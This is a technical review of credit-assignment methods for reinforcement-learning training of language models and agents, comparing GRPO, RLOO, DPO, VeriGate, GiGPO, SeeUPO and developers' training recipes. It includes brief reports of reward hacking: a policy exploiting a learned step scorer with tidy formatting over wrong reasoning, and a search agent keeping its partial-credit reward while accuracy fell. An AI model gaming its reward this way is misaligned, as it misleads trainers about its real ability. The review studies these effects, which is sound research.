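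*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits exploitation of the step scorer by using it only when the answers provide no information. GRPO learns nothing from a group of solutions that are all wrong, which happens often on hard problems. After one pass through the MATH training set, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still got no right answer on 39.9% of the problems, down from 45.6%. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, the figure was 78.2%.

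When a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate is identical to GRPO. When all the answers are wrong, it uses a process reward model to score each step instead. It then adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps. To turn these sums into advantages, VeriGate subtracts their average over the group and divides by their standard deviation. All tokens in a step get the same advantage.

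The reported gains over GRPO, averaged as relative improvements on six benchmarks, are about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The average score rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. More than two thirds of the 12% comes from AIME, where the larger model's accuracy rose from 6.7% to 10.0%, or from two solved problems to three.

Several variants of the smaller model make it possible to separate the gate from the finer credit. The scores here are averages over the six benchmarks:

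| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, answers only | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO, answers only | 26.6 |
| Step scores multiplied into one score per response, on all problems | 10.0 |
| The same, only for all-wrong groups | 26.7 |
| Step-level advantages, on all problems | 21.7 |
| VeriGate: step-level advantages, only for all-wrong groups | 27.8 |

Replacing the checked answers with a learned score for the whole response sharply reduced performance, and adding the gate recovered nearly all of the loss. With the gate in place, step-level advantages scored about one point higher than a single score per response. Dr. GRPO, which uses no process reward model, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate and beat it on the MATH benchmark. The gate therefore mattered much more than the step-level advantages. The larger model was less sensitive, scoring only about one point below GRPO when trained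 with the single learned score and no gate.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages don't change if the policy finds a trick that raises all the summed scores in a group by the same amount or multiplies them by the same factor. The proof doesn't cover a writing style that adds 0.1 to the score of every step, because each sum includes a step's score and the scores of all later steps. This style adds 0.5 to the sum for a step with four more to come but only 0.1 to the sum for the last step, so a solution with more steps gains more from it.

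To look for exploitation directly, they trained on problems that a model still couldn't solve after a round of GRPO, and graded the solutions with a second process reward model that wasn't used in training. The policy trained on the single learned score averaged 0.51 on the reward model used in its training and 0.03 on the independent one. Its solutions had a tidy step-by-step format but contained basic errors. VeriGate's scores were 0.20 and 0.14, so its improvement transferred much better to the independent reward model. But both policies answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly.

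## Evidence from tasks with many turns and tool calls

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, for example by searching the web, running code or talking to a user. At each turn the model writes a response, which may contain a tool call, and the environment (a program, a website or a person) replies. The complete exchange is called an episode, and it often gets a single score at the end. Zhang cites a set-up for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, in which episodes averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, nearly six times as many tokens as DeepSeek-R1's average solution to an AIME problem.

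Tasks with many turns and tool calls produce long sequences, which make credit assignment noisier, as in mathematics. The replies the model receives add another difficulty, because the model doesn't generate them.

### Why an episode is not one choice

Let $s_k$ be all the text before turn $k$, $a_k$ the model's response and $o_{k+1}$ the environment's reply. The probability of an episode $\tau$ with $K$ turns is

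$$p_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\, P(o_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k).$$

The model controls only the factors $\pi_\theta$. Servers time out, web pages change and users answer unpredictably. A reply can also depend on things the model has never seen, such as the other records in a database from which it has read only one.

RLOO can still treat the episode as one action. The environment's factors in the episode's probability don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient of the log-probability. The gradient estimate remains correct on average if the trainer leaves the environment's text out of the loss, as Wang and Ammanabrolu do in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

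DPO has a deeper problem, because its formula for the optimal policy assumes that the model can choose how often each outcome occurs. Suppose an agent sends a correct request to a server that fails half the time, and success earns a reward of 1. At $\beta = 1$, the formula would make 73% of episodes successful, but no policy can make the server more reliable. The token-level derivation of DPO shows where the error enters. With random replies, the log-ratios of the best achievable policy add up to

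$$\sum_k \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)} = R - V^*(x) - \sum_k \Big( V^*(s_{k+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{k+1}) \mid s_k, a_k\big] \Big).$$

The last sum is luck, meaning how much better or worse each reply was than the average reply to the same action. Within a single response, this sum is zero. The value of the prompt cancels between two episodes for the same task, but the luck doesn't.

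For example, suppose DPO learns from two episodes in which the agent sent the same request and the server failed in only one. The agent's text before the failure is the same in both episodes, so it cancels out of the loss. DPO then lowers the probability of everything the agent wrote after the failure, including a sensible second attempt. Comparing two reactions to the same failure would avoid this.

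### A bad tool call at turn 3

A trainer can keep the bandit view by treating either the whole episode or each turn as one action. Suppose an agent has 20 turns to fix a bug and succeeds half the time. In one failed episode, it edits the wrong file at turn 3.

| Turn | What happens | Chance of success before | Change due to the agent | Change due to the reply | Weight with the episode as the action |
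|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent runs the tests | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | It requests a log, and the server times out | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | It edits the wrong file | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4–20 | It never corrects the edit | 0.1 | −0.1 in total | 0 | −0.5 each |

If the whole episode is the action, running the tests gets the same penalty as the wrong edit. If each turn is an action and the values are accurate, turn 3 gets −0.3, turns 1 and 2 get 0, and the last 17 turns share −0.1. These advantages add up to −0.4, and the remaining 0.1 of the penalty comes from the timeout, which isn't any turn's fault. *RTPO* (2026) likewise describes an episode's advantage as a mixture of a turn's own effect, the state the turn started from and later chance.

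Besides treating each turn as an action, the trainer needs an estimate of what each turn contributed to produce these numbers. With only the final score, REINFORCE gives every turn −0.5 again, just as splitting a response into tokens changes nothing.

Even with such an estimate, every token in turn 3 gets −0.3, including any correct reasoning before the tool call. POAD, a 2024 method, therefore splits each turn's action into its tokens. *VETTA* (2026) trains one value network with two outputs, one for turns and one for tokens. It centres the token advantages within each response, then combines them with the turn's advantage.

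Trainers can also reduce the role of luck by discarding some episodes. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) trains a search agent with a modified RLOO and discards episodes that failed because of timeouts or server errors. This is safe if the failures are unrelated to the agent's choices, but it would keep training from penalizing a habit of querying unreliable sites. The method also discards some episodes that run too long or use up all their turns. This is riskier because the agent partly controls how long it takes, and it isn't penalized for wandering in the discarded episodes.

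### How much routine turns cost

Pernot and Retault (2026) argue in *Drowning in Routine* that the disadvantage of episode-level credit depends less on the number of turns than on the fraction of turns that matter, which they call decision density, $\rho$. A coding agent's choice of which file to patch may determine whether it succeeds, whereas several ways of running the same tests are usually equivalent. Such routine turns add nothing to the average gradient, but they add noise if the trainer gives them the episode's weight. With perfect value estimates and a fixed number of important decisions, turn-level credit improves the signal-to-noise ratio over episode-level credit by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$.

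This was tested on a small transformer that moved through a tree of doors. At some points only one door was correct, and at the others all doors were equivalent.

| Turns that matter | Advantage in signal-to-noise ratio | Training steps needed by the episode-level method, relative to turn-level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 51 | 17.4 times | 2.1 times |
| All | 2.3 times | About the same |

Averaging alone would take about 300 times as many episodes to make up a 17-fold difference in signal-to-noise ratio, yet the episode-level method needed only about twice as many training steps as the turn-level method. The step count also excludes the extra continuations that the turn-level method sampled to estimate values. Gradient noise was therefore a poor predictor of how much training each method needed, at least in this toy environment. Pernot and Retault ran no experiments with language-model agents,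 and nobody had measured the decision density of real agent tasks.

Zhang estimates in one passage that 100 turns make the signal for each action about 100 times worse than in single-turn reasoning, but writes elsewhere that no such general multiplier exists. The second statement fits this analysis better. Pernot and Retault also find that once errors in the value estimates add more noise than the routine turns would, turn-level credit stops improving as decisions become rarer.

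### What a log can reveal about a turn

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. Of these, 56 propose ways to assign credit and 13 cover closely related topics. Among the 56, 31 deal at least partly with agents, 21 with reasoning and four with groups of agents. Zhang classifies both RLOO and GRPO as episode-level methods.

The methods for agents obtain their estimates in very different ways. AgentPRM trains a value network on the agent's turns. It reports eight times better sample efficiency than labelling turns by sampling continuations, which requires running the environment repeatedly. SWEET-RL gives its value network information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer. HCAPO uses a language model to review a finished episode and generate alternatives to each turn. Others use the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a reward among contributors by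 averaging what each one adds.

Two propositions in the survey help to judge such estimates. The first is that a trainer can measure a turn's effect by restoring the exact state before it, running the original action and an alternative, and continuing both under the same rules. The average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect relative to that alternative. For a single response, feeding the text back to the model nearly restores the state. For an agent, the trainer must also restore files, databases and anything else that affects the replies.

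The second proposition is that a text log may not even determine whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a log shows an agent that queries database A half the time and database B the other half, and always succeeds. A setting missing from the log determined each choice. Two worlds fit this log equally well:

| Hidden setting | Agent's choice | Result | The other choice in world 1 | The other choice in world 2 |
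|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Success | B would fail | B would succeed |
| 2 | B | Success | A would succeed | A would fail |

Choosing A raises the chance of success by ½ in world 1, where A always works and B works half the time, but lowers it by ½ in world 2. We cannot determine from the log which world we are in, however many episodes it contains.

This seriously limits methods that judge old logs, including language models that look back over an episode, but it is less of a problem for RLOO. The counterexample requires the hidden setting to influence the agent's choice, whereas an agent in training picks at random from probabilities that depend only on the text it is given. Over many episodes, each choice is therefore tried under the same mix of settings, and the better choice earns the higher average reward.

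### Comparing actions from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, found a cheap substitute for restoring states. Their method, GiGPO, runs eight attempts at a task and looks for states that recur, such as the same room or web page. It compares the actions that the agent took from each of these states by the discounted reward that followed. A turn's total advantage is

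$$A_{i,k} = A^{\text{episode}}_i + \omega\, A^{\text{state}}_{i,k},$$

where the first term is the usual group-relative advantage of the episode, the second compares actions from the same state, and $\omega$ is 1 in the experiments. The tasks were household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5, averaged over three runs.

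| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| RLOO | 69.7 | 52.1 | 75.5 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, not divided by standard deviation | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

The method in the last row is the closest to RLOO with state comparisons added, and it scores 10 to 16 points higher than RLOO. GiGPO used the same number of attempts, and its extra calculations added about half a second to a six-minute iteration. Removing the state comparisons clearly lowered its success rate, especially on harder tasks.

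However, part of the gain may come from discounting. If the agent clicks on a wrong item, goes back and then buys the right one, both clicks lead to success. GiGPO scores the second click higher only because the reward came sooner after it. It therefore rewards speed as well as good choices, whereas RLOO's episode score doesn't reward speed.

*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later reran the 1.5-billion-parameter ALFWorld experiment and reproduced GiGPO's advantage over GRPO, with scores of 85.5% and 75.8%. Differences between the refinements of GiGPO are less consistent. One refinement, HGPO, beat GiGPO by 2.3 points in this rerun but trailed it by almost 4 points on validation tasks in the paper's larger runs.

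GiGPO works because different histories in ALFWorld lead back to the same room. Jia and colleagues' theorem about outcome supervision is most useful in this situation. But two states that look alike may differ in ways that matter. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes two visits to the same countertop. The agent is empty-handed both times, but before one of the visits it had already found and moved the target object. Comparing actions across these visits partly measures that earlier progress. Exact matches may also be rare in more complex environments, and without any matches GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

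The results for PPO suggest that a value network does not always improve credit assignment. On ALFWorld, PPO trailed RLOO by 15 points with the smaller model and led by 5 with the larger one. Wang and Ammanabrolu found that PPO worked with both model sizes in TextWorld, a text adventure game. On quests that need eight correct actions, it raised the success rate from 1% to 59% with the smaller model and from 28% to 72% with the larger one. They also report stable learning with RLOO, which has no value network. *Turn-PPO* (2025) keeps the value network but treats each turn as one action. According to Zhang, this made training more stable than with ordinary PPO on WebShop and the puzzle game Sokoban.

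### Preferences over conversations

To train a model on recorded conversations with users, developers often apply DPO to the last reply and treat everything before it as the prompt. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses. The model never learns how an early reply affects the rest of the conversation, and it trains on another model's conversations.

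Their method, REFUEL, lets the current policy talk to a simulated user and picks a random turn $h$. The policy writes two replies, $a_h$ and $a_h'$, to the same conversation so far, and then continues both conversations to the end. A reward model scores the complete conversations as $R$ and $R'$. The new policy minimises

$$\Big( \frac{1}{\eta}\Big[ \log \frac{\pi(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_h \mid s_h)} - \log \frac{\pi(a_h' \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_h' \mid s_h)} \Big] - (R - R') \Big)^2,$$

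where $\eta$ controls how far the policy moves. This keeps the bandit view for each turn. Both replies follow the same text, so the normalising constant cancels as it does in DPO. The user's later answers are still random, but a squared loss fits the average of $R - R'$, so luck adds noise without changing the target.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model playing the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. REFUEL uses the loss from REBEL, a single-turn method.

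| Reply trained | Conversation before it | RLOO | DPO | REBEL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last, from recorded replies | Recorded | 46.4 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Last, from new replies | Recorded | 44.3 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| Last, from new replies | New | 48.0 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Any, with the rest of the conversation | Recorded | 50.2 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| Any, with the rest of the conversation | New | not tested | not tested | 56.6 (REFUEL) |

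The last column isolates the effect of the data and the horizon, because the loss stays the same. Training on new conversations and training on any turn helped about equally, and REFUEL, which does both, gained another 2.4 points, a small gain for a test of 500 conversations. The gain was concentrated in the later turns, as expected if the model had learned to plan ahead. In the first turn, REFUEL did worse than several single-turn methods. Most of the RLOO models did worse than the untrained model, which suggests a training problem unrelated to the choice of action.

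In a second experiment, the user's questions came from a dataset and didn't depend on the model's replies. On the same reasoning dataset, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons, while RLOO won 70.2% when it trained on only the last reply of new conversations. RLOO's win rate fell to 33.3% when it trained on any turn of recorded conversations, and REBEL's fell similarly. Extending credit over several turns can therefore lower performance if the conversations come from a different policy.

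### Updating the last turn first

*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats each turn as the action of a separate imaginary agent, although one model generates every turn. For each batch of episodes, it updates the policy on the last turns first, then on the turns before them, and so on back to the first. All turns start from the same episode-level advantage. After each update, SeeUPO multiplies the advantage by the importance ratio of the turn it has just trained on, and uses the result to train on the turn before.

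Suppose an episode failed with an advantage of −0.5, and the update makes its last response 0.9 times as likely as before. The turn before it then gets an advantage of −0.45. The penalty is smaller because the policy has become less likely to make the later mistake. In theory, repeating this process leads to the best policy, because the policy learns what to do at each turn given that later turns are already as good as possible.

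Hu and colleagues tested SeeUPO on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a test of tool calls. Episodes had at most ten turns, and each success rate is an average over four attempts per task.

| Method | AppWorld, Qwen2.5 14B | BFCL, Qwen2.5 14B | AppWorld, Qwen3 14B | BFCL, Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.8 | 25.5 | 20.2 | 40.3 |
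| PPO | 40.8 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 43.8 |
| GRPO | 35.5 | 46.3 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| GSPO | 24.1 | 50.8 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| SeeUPO | 50.9 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 58.0 |

SeeUPO led in every column but took about 1.5 times as long per training step. Its reverse order, which is central to the theory, explains only part of the lead. With Qwen3, SeeUPO averaged 60.8% in reverse order and 55.2% in natural order, while GRPO averaged 42.4%. Natural order therefore kept about two thirds of the gain over GRPO, but random order removed it entirely. Without normalisation, SeeUPO's AppWorld score fell to 39.9%, slightly below GRPO's. With GRPO's kind of normalisation it scored 62.4%, so normalisation alone can't explain the difference between the methods.

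The experiments didn't include RLOO. Hu and colleagues prove that REINFORCE with a group baseline converges if the trainer doesn't discount rewards, but they doubt that agent training can meet this condition. Their doubt seems misplaced for episodes with a fixed limit on turns and one final score, because the trainer can set the discount factor to 1.

### Agents trained with one score per episode

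Several strong agents have been trained with methods that give the whole episode one advantage. One is LOOP, which uses RLOO's advantage in PPO's clipped objective. Feng and colleagues credited it in 2025 with the best results on AppWorld. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that LOOP is exactly RLOO when it makes one update per batch. Wan and colleagues trained a research agent with RLOO, and over time it learned to write longer episodes and open more web pages than its GRPO counterpart.

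Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for episode-level credit in *Explore More, Drift Less*. They argue that trainers turn to rewards for single turns because they sample too few attempts at each task. If an agent solves a hard task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains both a success and a failure only 34% of the time. With 32 attempts this rises to 81%, so the task provides a training signal far more often. Their method, CANOPY, is GRPO with large groups, one update per batch, a light KL penalty and equal weight for every token the agent writes. An episode earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

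Qwen3 14B trained this way topped AppWorld's public leaderboard in February 2026, completing 86.9% of the normal test tasks and 67.6% of the harder ones. A similar recipe raised Qwen3.5 9B's score on SWE-bench Verified by 16.6 points. The leaderboard entries differ in their base models and in how they sample and run the agent, so the ranking doesn't show that episode-level credit is better than turn-level credit.

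Hu and colleagues' GRPO baseline started from the same Qwen3 14B and reached 40.4% on AppWorld, 23 points below SeeUPO and 46 points below CANOPY's result on the normal tasks. The two groups probably used different test tasks, and CANOPY's agent could take dozens of turns, while Hu and colleagues allowed ten. Even so, the difference between these gaps suggests that the number of attempts and the length of the episodes can matter at least as much as whether each turn gets its own advantage.

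## What developers' published training methods show

Developers of large models have to choose a training method before researchers agree on the best one, and several publish their choice. This is evidence that the method works well enough to ship, but developers don't choose on quality alone. The method also has to fit into memory, and a team often keeps one because its code already works. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an account of training on one or a few graphics processors (GPUs), adds that published runs are the small fraction that worked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they train their strongest models, so most of the evidence comes from developers who release their models' weights.

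### DPO in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used DPO on a model with 405 billion parameters. After pretraining, Meta trained the model in six rounds. In each round, it collected new human preferences, fine-tuned the model on example answers and then applied DPO. Meta also trained a reward model, but used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers as fine-tuning examples, not for reinforcement learning.

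Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but it gives no scores alongside this claim. Most of the DPO pairs came from the latest batch, with responses from the best models of earlier rounds. This is closer to the semi-online DPO that Lanchantin and colleagues tested than to DPO on a fixed dataset, so Llama 3 is poor evidence for the latter.

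Meta changed the loss in two ways that address problems researchers have found in DPO. First, although it relied on preferences between whole responses, it left out special formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response. When these tokens counted, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta suspects that, because the tokens appear in both responses, DPO was trying to make them both more and less likely. Second, Meta added an imitation loss with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop the preferred response from losing probability.

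Meta also used judgements of individual steps and messages, but to build the training data. For mathematics, it trained reward models that score individual steps, and used them to discard solutions with wrong reasoning. For conversations with tool calls, annotators compared two possible messages at the same point, which gives each turn its own feedback. A developer can therefore find step labels useful even if its loss has no step rewards.

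### DPO as preparation for reinforcement learning

The Allen Institute trains its Olmo models first by imitation, then with DPO, and finally with online reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For the last stage, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports using PPO for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and GRPO for the later 32-billion-parameter model. With GRPO, the institute no longer needed a reward model at this stage. A program was already checking the answers, so the institute had probably used the reward model to initialize PPO's value network.

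*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an unusual use of DPO to train a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. The preferred responses came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, and no human judged individual pairs. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate only the preferred responses lowered its average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. The model therefore learned something from the contrast that it did not learn from the better responses alone, even though the responses were long and came from other models.

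The institute then tested each stage with and without the other:

| Training of the 7B model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Then DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so small differences mean little. On average, DPO added 2.6 points, reinforcement learning 1.8, and the two together 4.0, so the model mostly learned different things from each. DPO helped more with programming, and only reinforcement learning improved instruction following.

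The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, shows a similar split. DPO raised its win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval from 42.2% to 69.7%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8%. Its mathematics score on the 2024 AIME rose from 12.7% to 35.2% with DPO and then to 67.8% with reinforcement learning. These results support using DPO for preferences and a group-based method for checkable tasks, although DPO alone nearly tripled the mathematics score. According to *Olmo 3*, most recent efforts to build reasoning models leave out preference tuning.

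### Group-based methods for both jobs

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes RLOO as Apple's main RLHF algorithm, used for both its on-device model and its larger server model. Apple uses RLOO to train on general replies, which a reward model scores, and on mathematics and science answers, which fixed rules check. The paper does not compare RLOO with DPO or GRPO in its account of this stage.

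Apple found that human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of the preference data. It therefore selected the prompts on which its models of the graders' judgements were most consistent, and reports gains of 4% on Arena-Hard and 7% on AlpacaEval over its previous set of text prompts. Dividing credit among tokens wouldn't remove this noise, because it comes from disagreement about which response is better.

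NVIDIA trained the models in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) with several methods, leaving preferences until last. It trained the largest, the 253-billion-parameter Ultra, with GRPO on scientific reasoning, then for fewer than 120 steps with RLOO on prompts containing up to ten instructions that a program could check. The final stage was 30 steps of GRPO against a reward model. For the 49-billion-parameter Super, NVIDIA omitted the reasoning stage. After RLOO, it trained Super on preferences with an online form of RPO, a relative of DPO, which raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1. NVIDIA doesn't explain why it used RLOO for instructions and GRPO for reasoning.

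DeepSeek relied on GRPO throughout. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained a model, R1-Zero, without any imitation stage. They rewarded it only for correct final answers and for following the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers put no constraints on the reasoning itself because they suspected that human-defined patterns would limit what the model could discover. They think the important ingredients are hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation.

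R1-Zero is strong evidence that one score per response can teach long reasoning. It doesn't show that step rewards would have done worse, since R1-Zero has no counterpart trained with them. The lack of constraints made R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1, DeepSeek added example answers and a second reinforcement-learning stage that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. That stage raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 62.1% to 87.6% without DPO.

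| Model | Method for preferences | Method for checkable tasks | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | DPO | Mainly imitation of checked solutions | Imitation, in each round |
| Olmo 3 Think | DPO, then a GRPO variant with a model as judge | The same GRPO variant | DPO |
| Apple's models | RLOO | RLOO | Both in one stage |
| Llama-Nemotron Super | Online RPO | RLOO | Checkable tasks |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | GRPO | GRPO, then RLOO | Checkable tasks |
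| DeepSeek-R1 | GRPO | GRPO | Checkable tasks |

Only Olmo 3 clearly uses DPO first and then a group-based method. None of the six trains a value network or adds separate rewards for reasoning steps. These reports date from July 2024 to December 2025, so practice may have changed since.

### Where the memory and time go

Memory is one reason to avoid a value network. The weights of Llama-Nemotron Ultra alone take up about 500 gigabytes. NVIDIA generated responses and trained the model on the same 576 GPUs, and had to work around shortages of both GPU and ordinary memory. A value network of the same size would have added another 500 gigabytes of weights, plus the memory needed to train them. Even without one, the reasoning stage took about 140,000 GPU-hours, or roughly ten days on those GPUs.

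Saving time is a weaker reason to omit the value network when responses are long. Responses in the Olmo 3 reasoning runs averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took most of the compute. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 machines generated responses and eight did the training, which spent 75% of their time waiting. In one typical run, a step lasted 1,000 seconds, of which training took 125. A value network as large as the policy might double those 125 seconds, but much of the extra work could fit into the waiting time. Estimating values by sampling continuations, as VinePPO does, would slow the runs far more because it adds to generation, which is already the slowest part.

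To reduce waiting, the Allen Institute updates the model while it is still generating responses. This made generation up to four times as fast without hurting accuracy. But one response can then contain tokens from several versions of the policy, so it is no longer a sample from any single version. The institute corrects for such mismatches with a separate importance ratio for each token. It combines this token-level view with the whole-response view by giving each response a single advantage, its score minus the group average, which is RLOO's advantage up to a constant factor.

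Apple also separates generation from training and runs both at the same time. This performed similarly to its earlier system, in which they took turns, but used 37.5% fewer devices and 75% less computing time.

Some generated responses contribute nothing to training. Verma describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with eight attempts per problem and a reward only for correct answers. In about 70% of the steps, every attempt failed and the gradient was exactly zero. Verma nearly stopped the run because it appeared to have failed, but the model was still learning from the other steps. The Allen Institute discards groups of responses with identical scores and samples new prompts until the batch is full. This keeps the gradient useful, but generating the discarded responses still takes compute.

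Partial credit would make identical scores rarer, but it brings back the problem of getting reliable labels. One of Verma's search agents earned partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one. Its reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma advises rewarding intermediate steps only when a trainer can check each one independently. A program can check the steps in some tasks, but seldom those in an ordinary chain of reasoning.

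### RLOO and GRPO side by side

The developers' reports don't compare RLOO with GRPO directly, but a smaller study does. Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, trained models to find the button or menu item that an instruction refers to in a screenshot. Starting from the same early checkpoint, they tried both algorithms:

| Benchmark | RLOO | GRPO |
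|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| OSWorld-G | 59.4 | 58.3 |
| Average | 65.7 | 65.3 |

Nearly all of the 0.4-point difference comes from OSWorld-G. The two runs may also have used different group sizes. GRPO's three scores are identical to those of a run with 32 responses per prompt in another of the study's tests, while the final RLOO models used eight. With eight responses, GRPO averaged 65.1 on the same benchmarks, so the conclusion would hardly change.

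Feizi and colleagues write that RLOO was more stable and gave better results, but elsewhere they call the comparison minimal and say they don't claim RLOO is superior. The second statement fits the numbers better. They chose RLOO because it is simple and related work had used it successfully, which shows how a method can spread without evidence that it beats the alternatives.

The test also provides little evidence about long responses, because the model output only a pair of screen coordinates, which left hardly any credit to divide within the response. Reinforcement learning had little room to make a difference, since it added only 2.0 points to the smaller final model and 1.3 to the larger, averaged over five benchmarks.

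The choice of evaluation can easily outweigh differences of this size. Verma tested a 14-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME before and after reinforcement learning. When the model always picked the most probable token, with its reasoning mode off, training appeared to raise its score by 16.7 points. With the reasoning mode on, the same trained model scored 23.6 points below the original. Comparing scores across developers' reports is therefore risky unless the tests match closely.

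Verma expects the practical difference between RLOO and GRPO to be modest at reasonable group sizes, and calls RLOO "slightly cleaner, not different in kind". This is a practitioner's judgement, without a head-to-head test to support it. Verma mentions only one difference, whether a response's own score counts towards its baseline, and the algebra for that difference agrees with the judgement.
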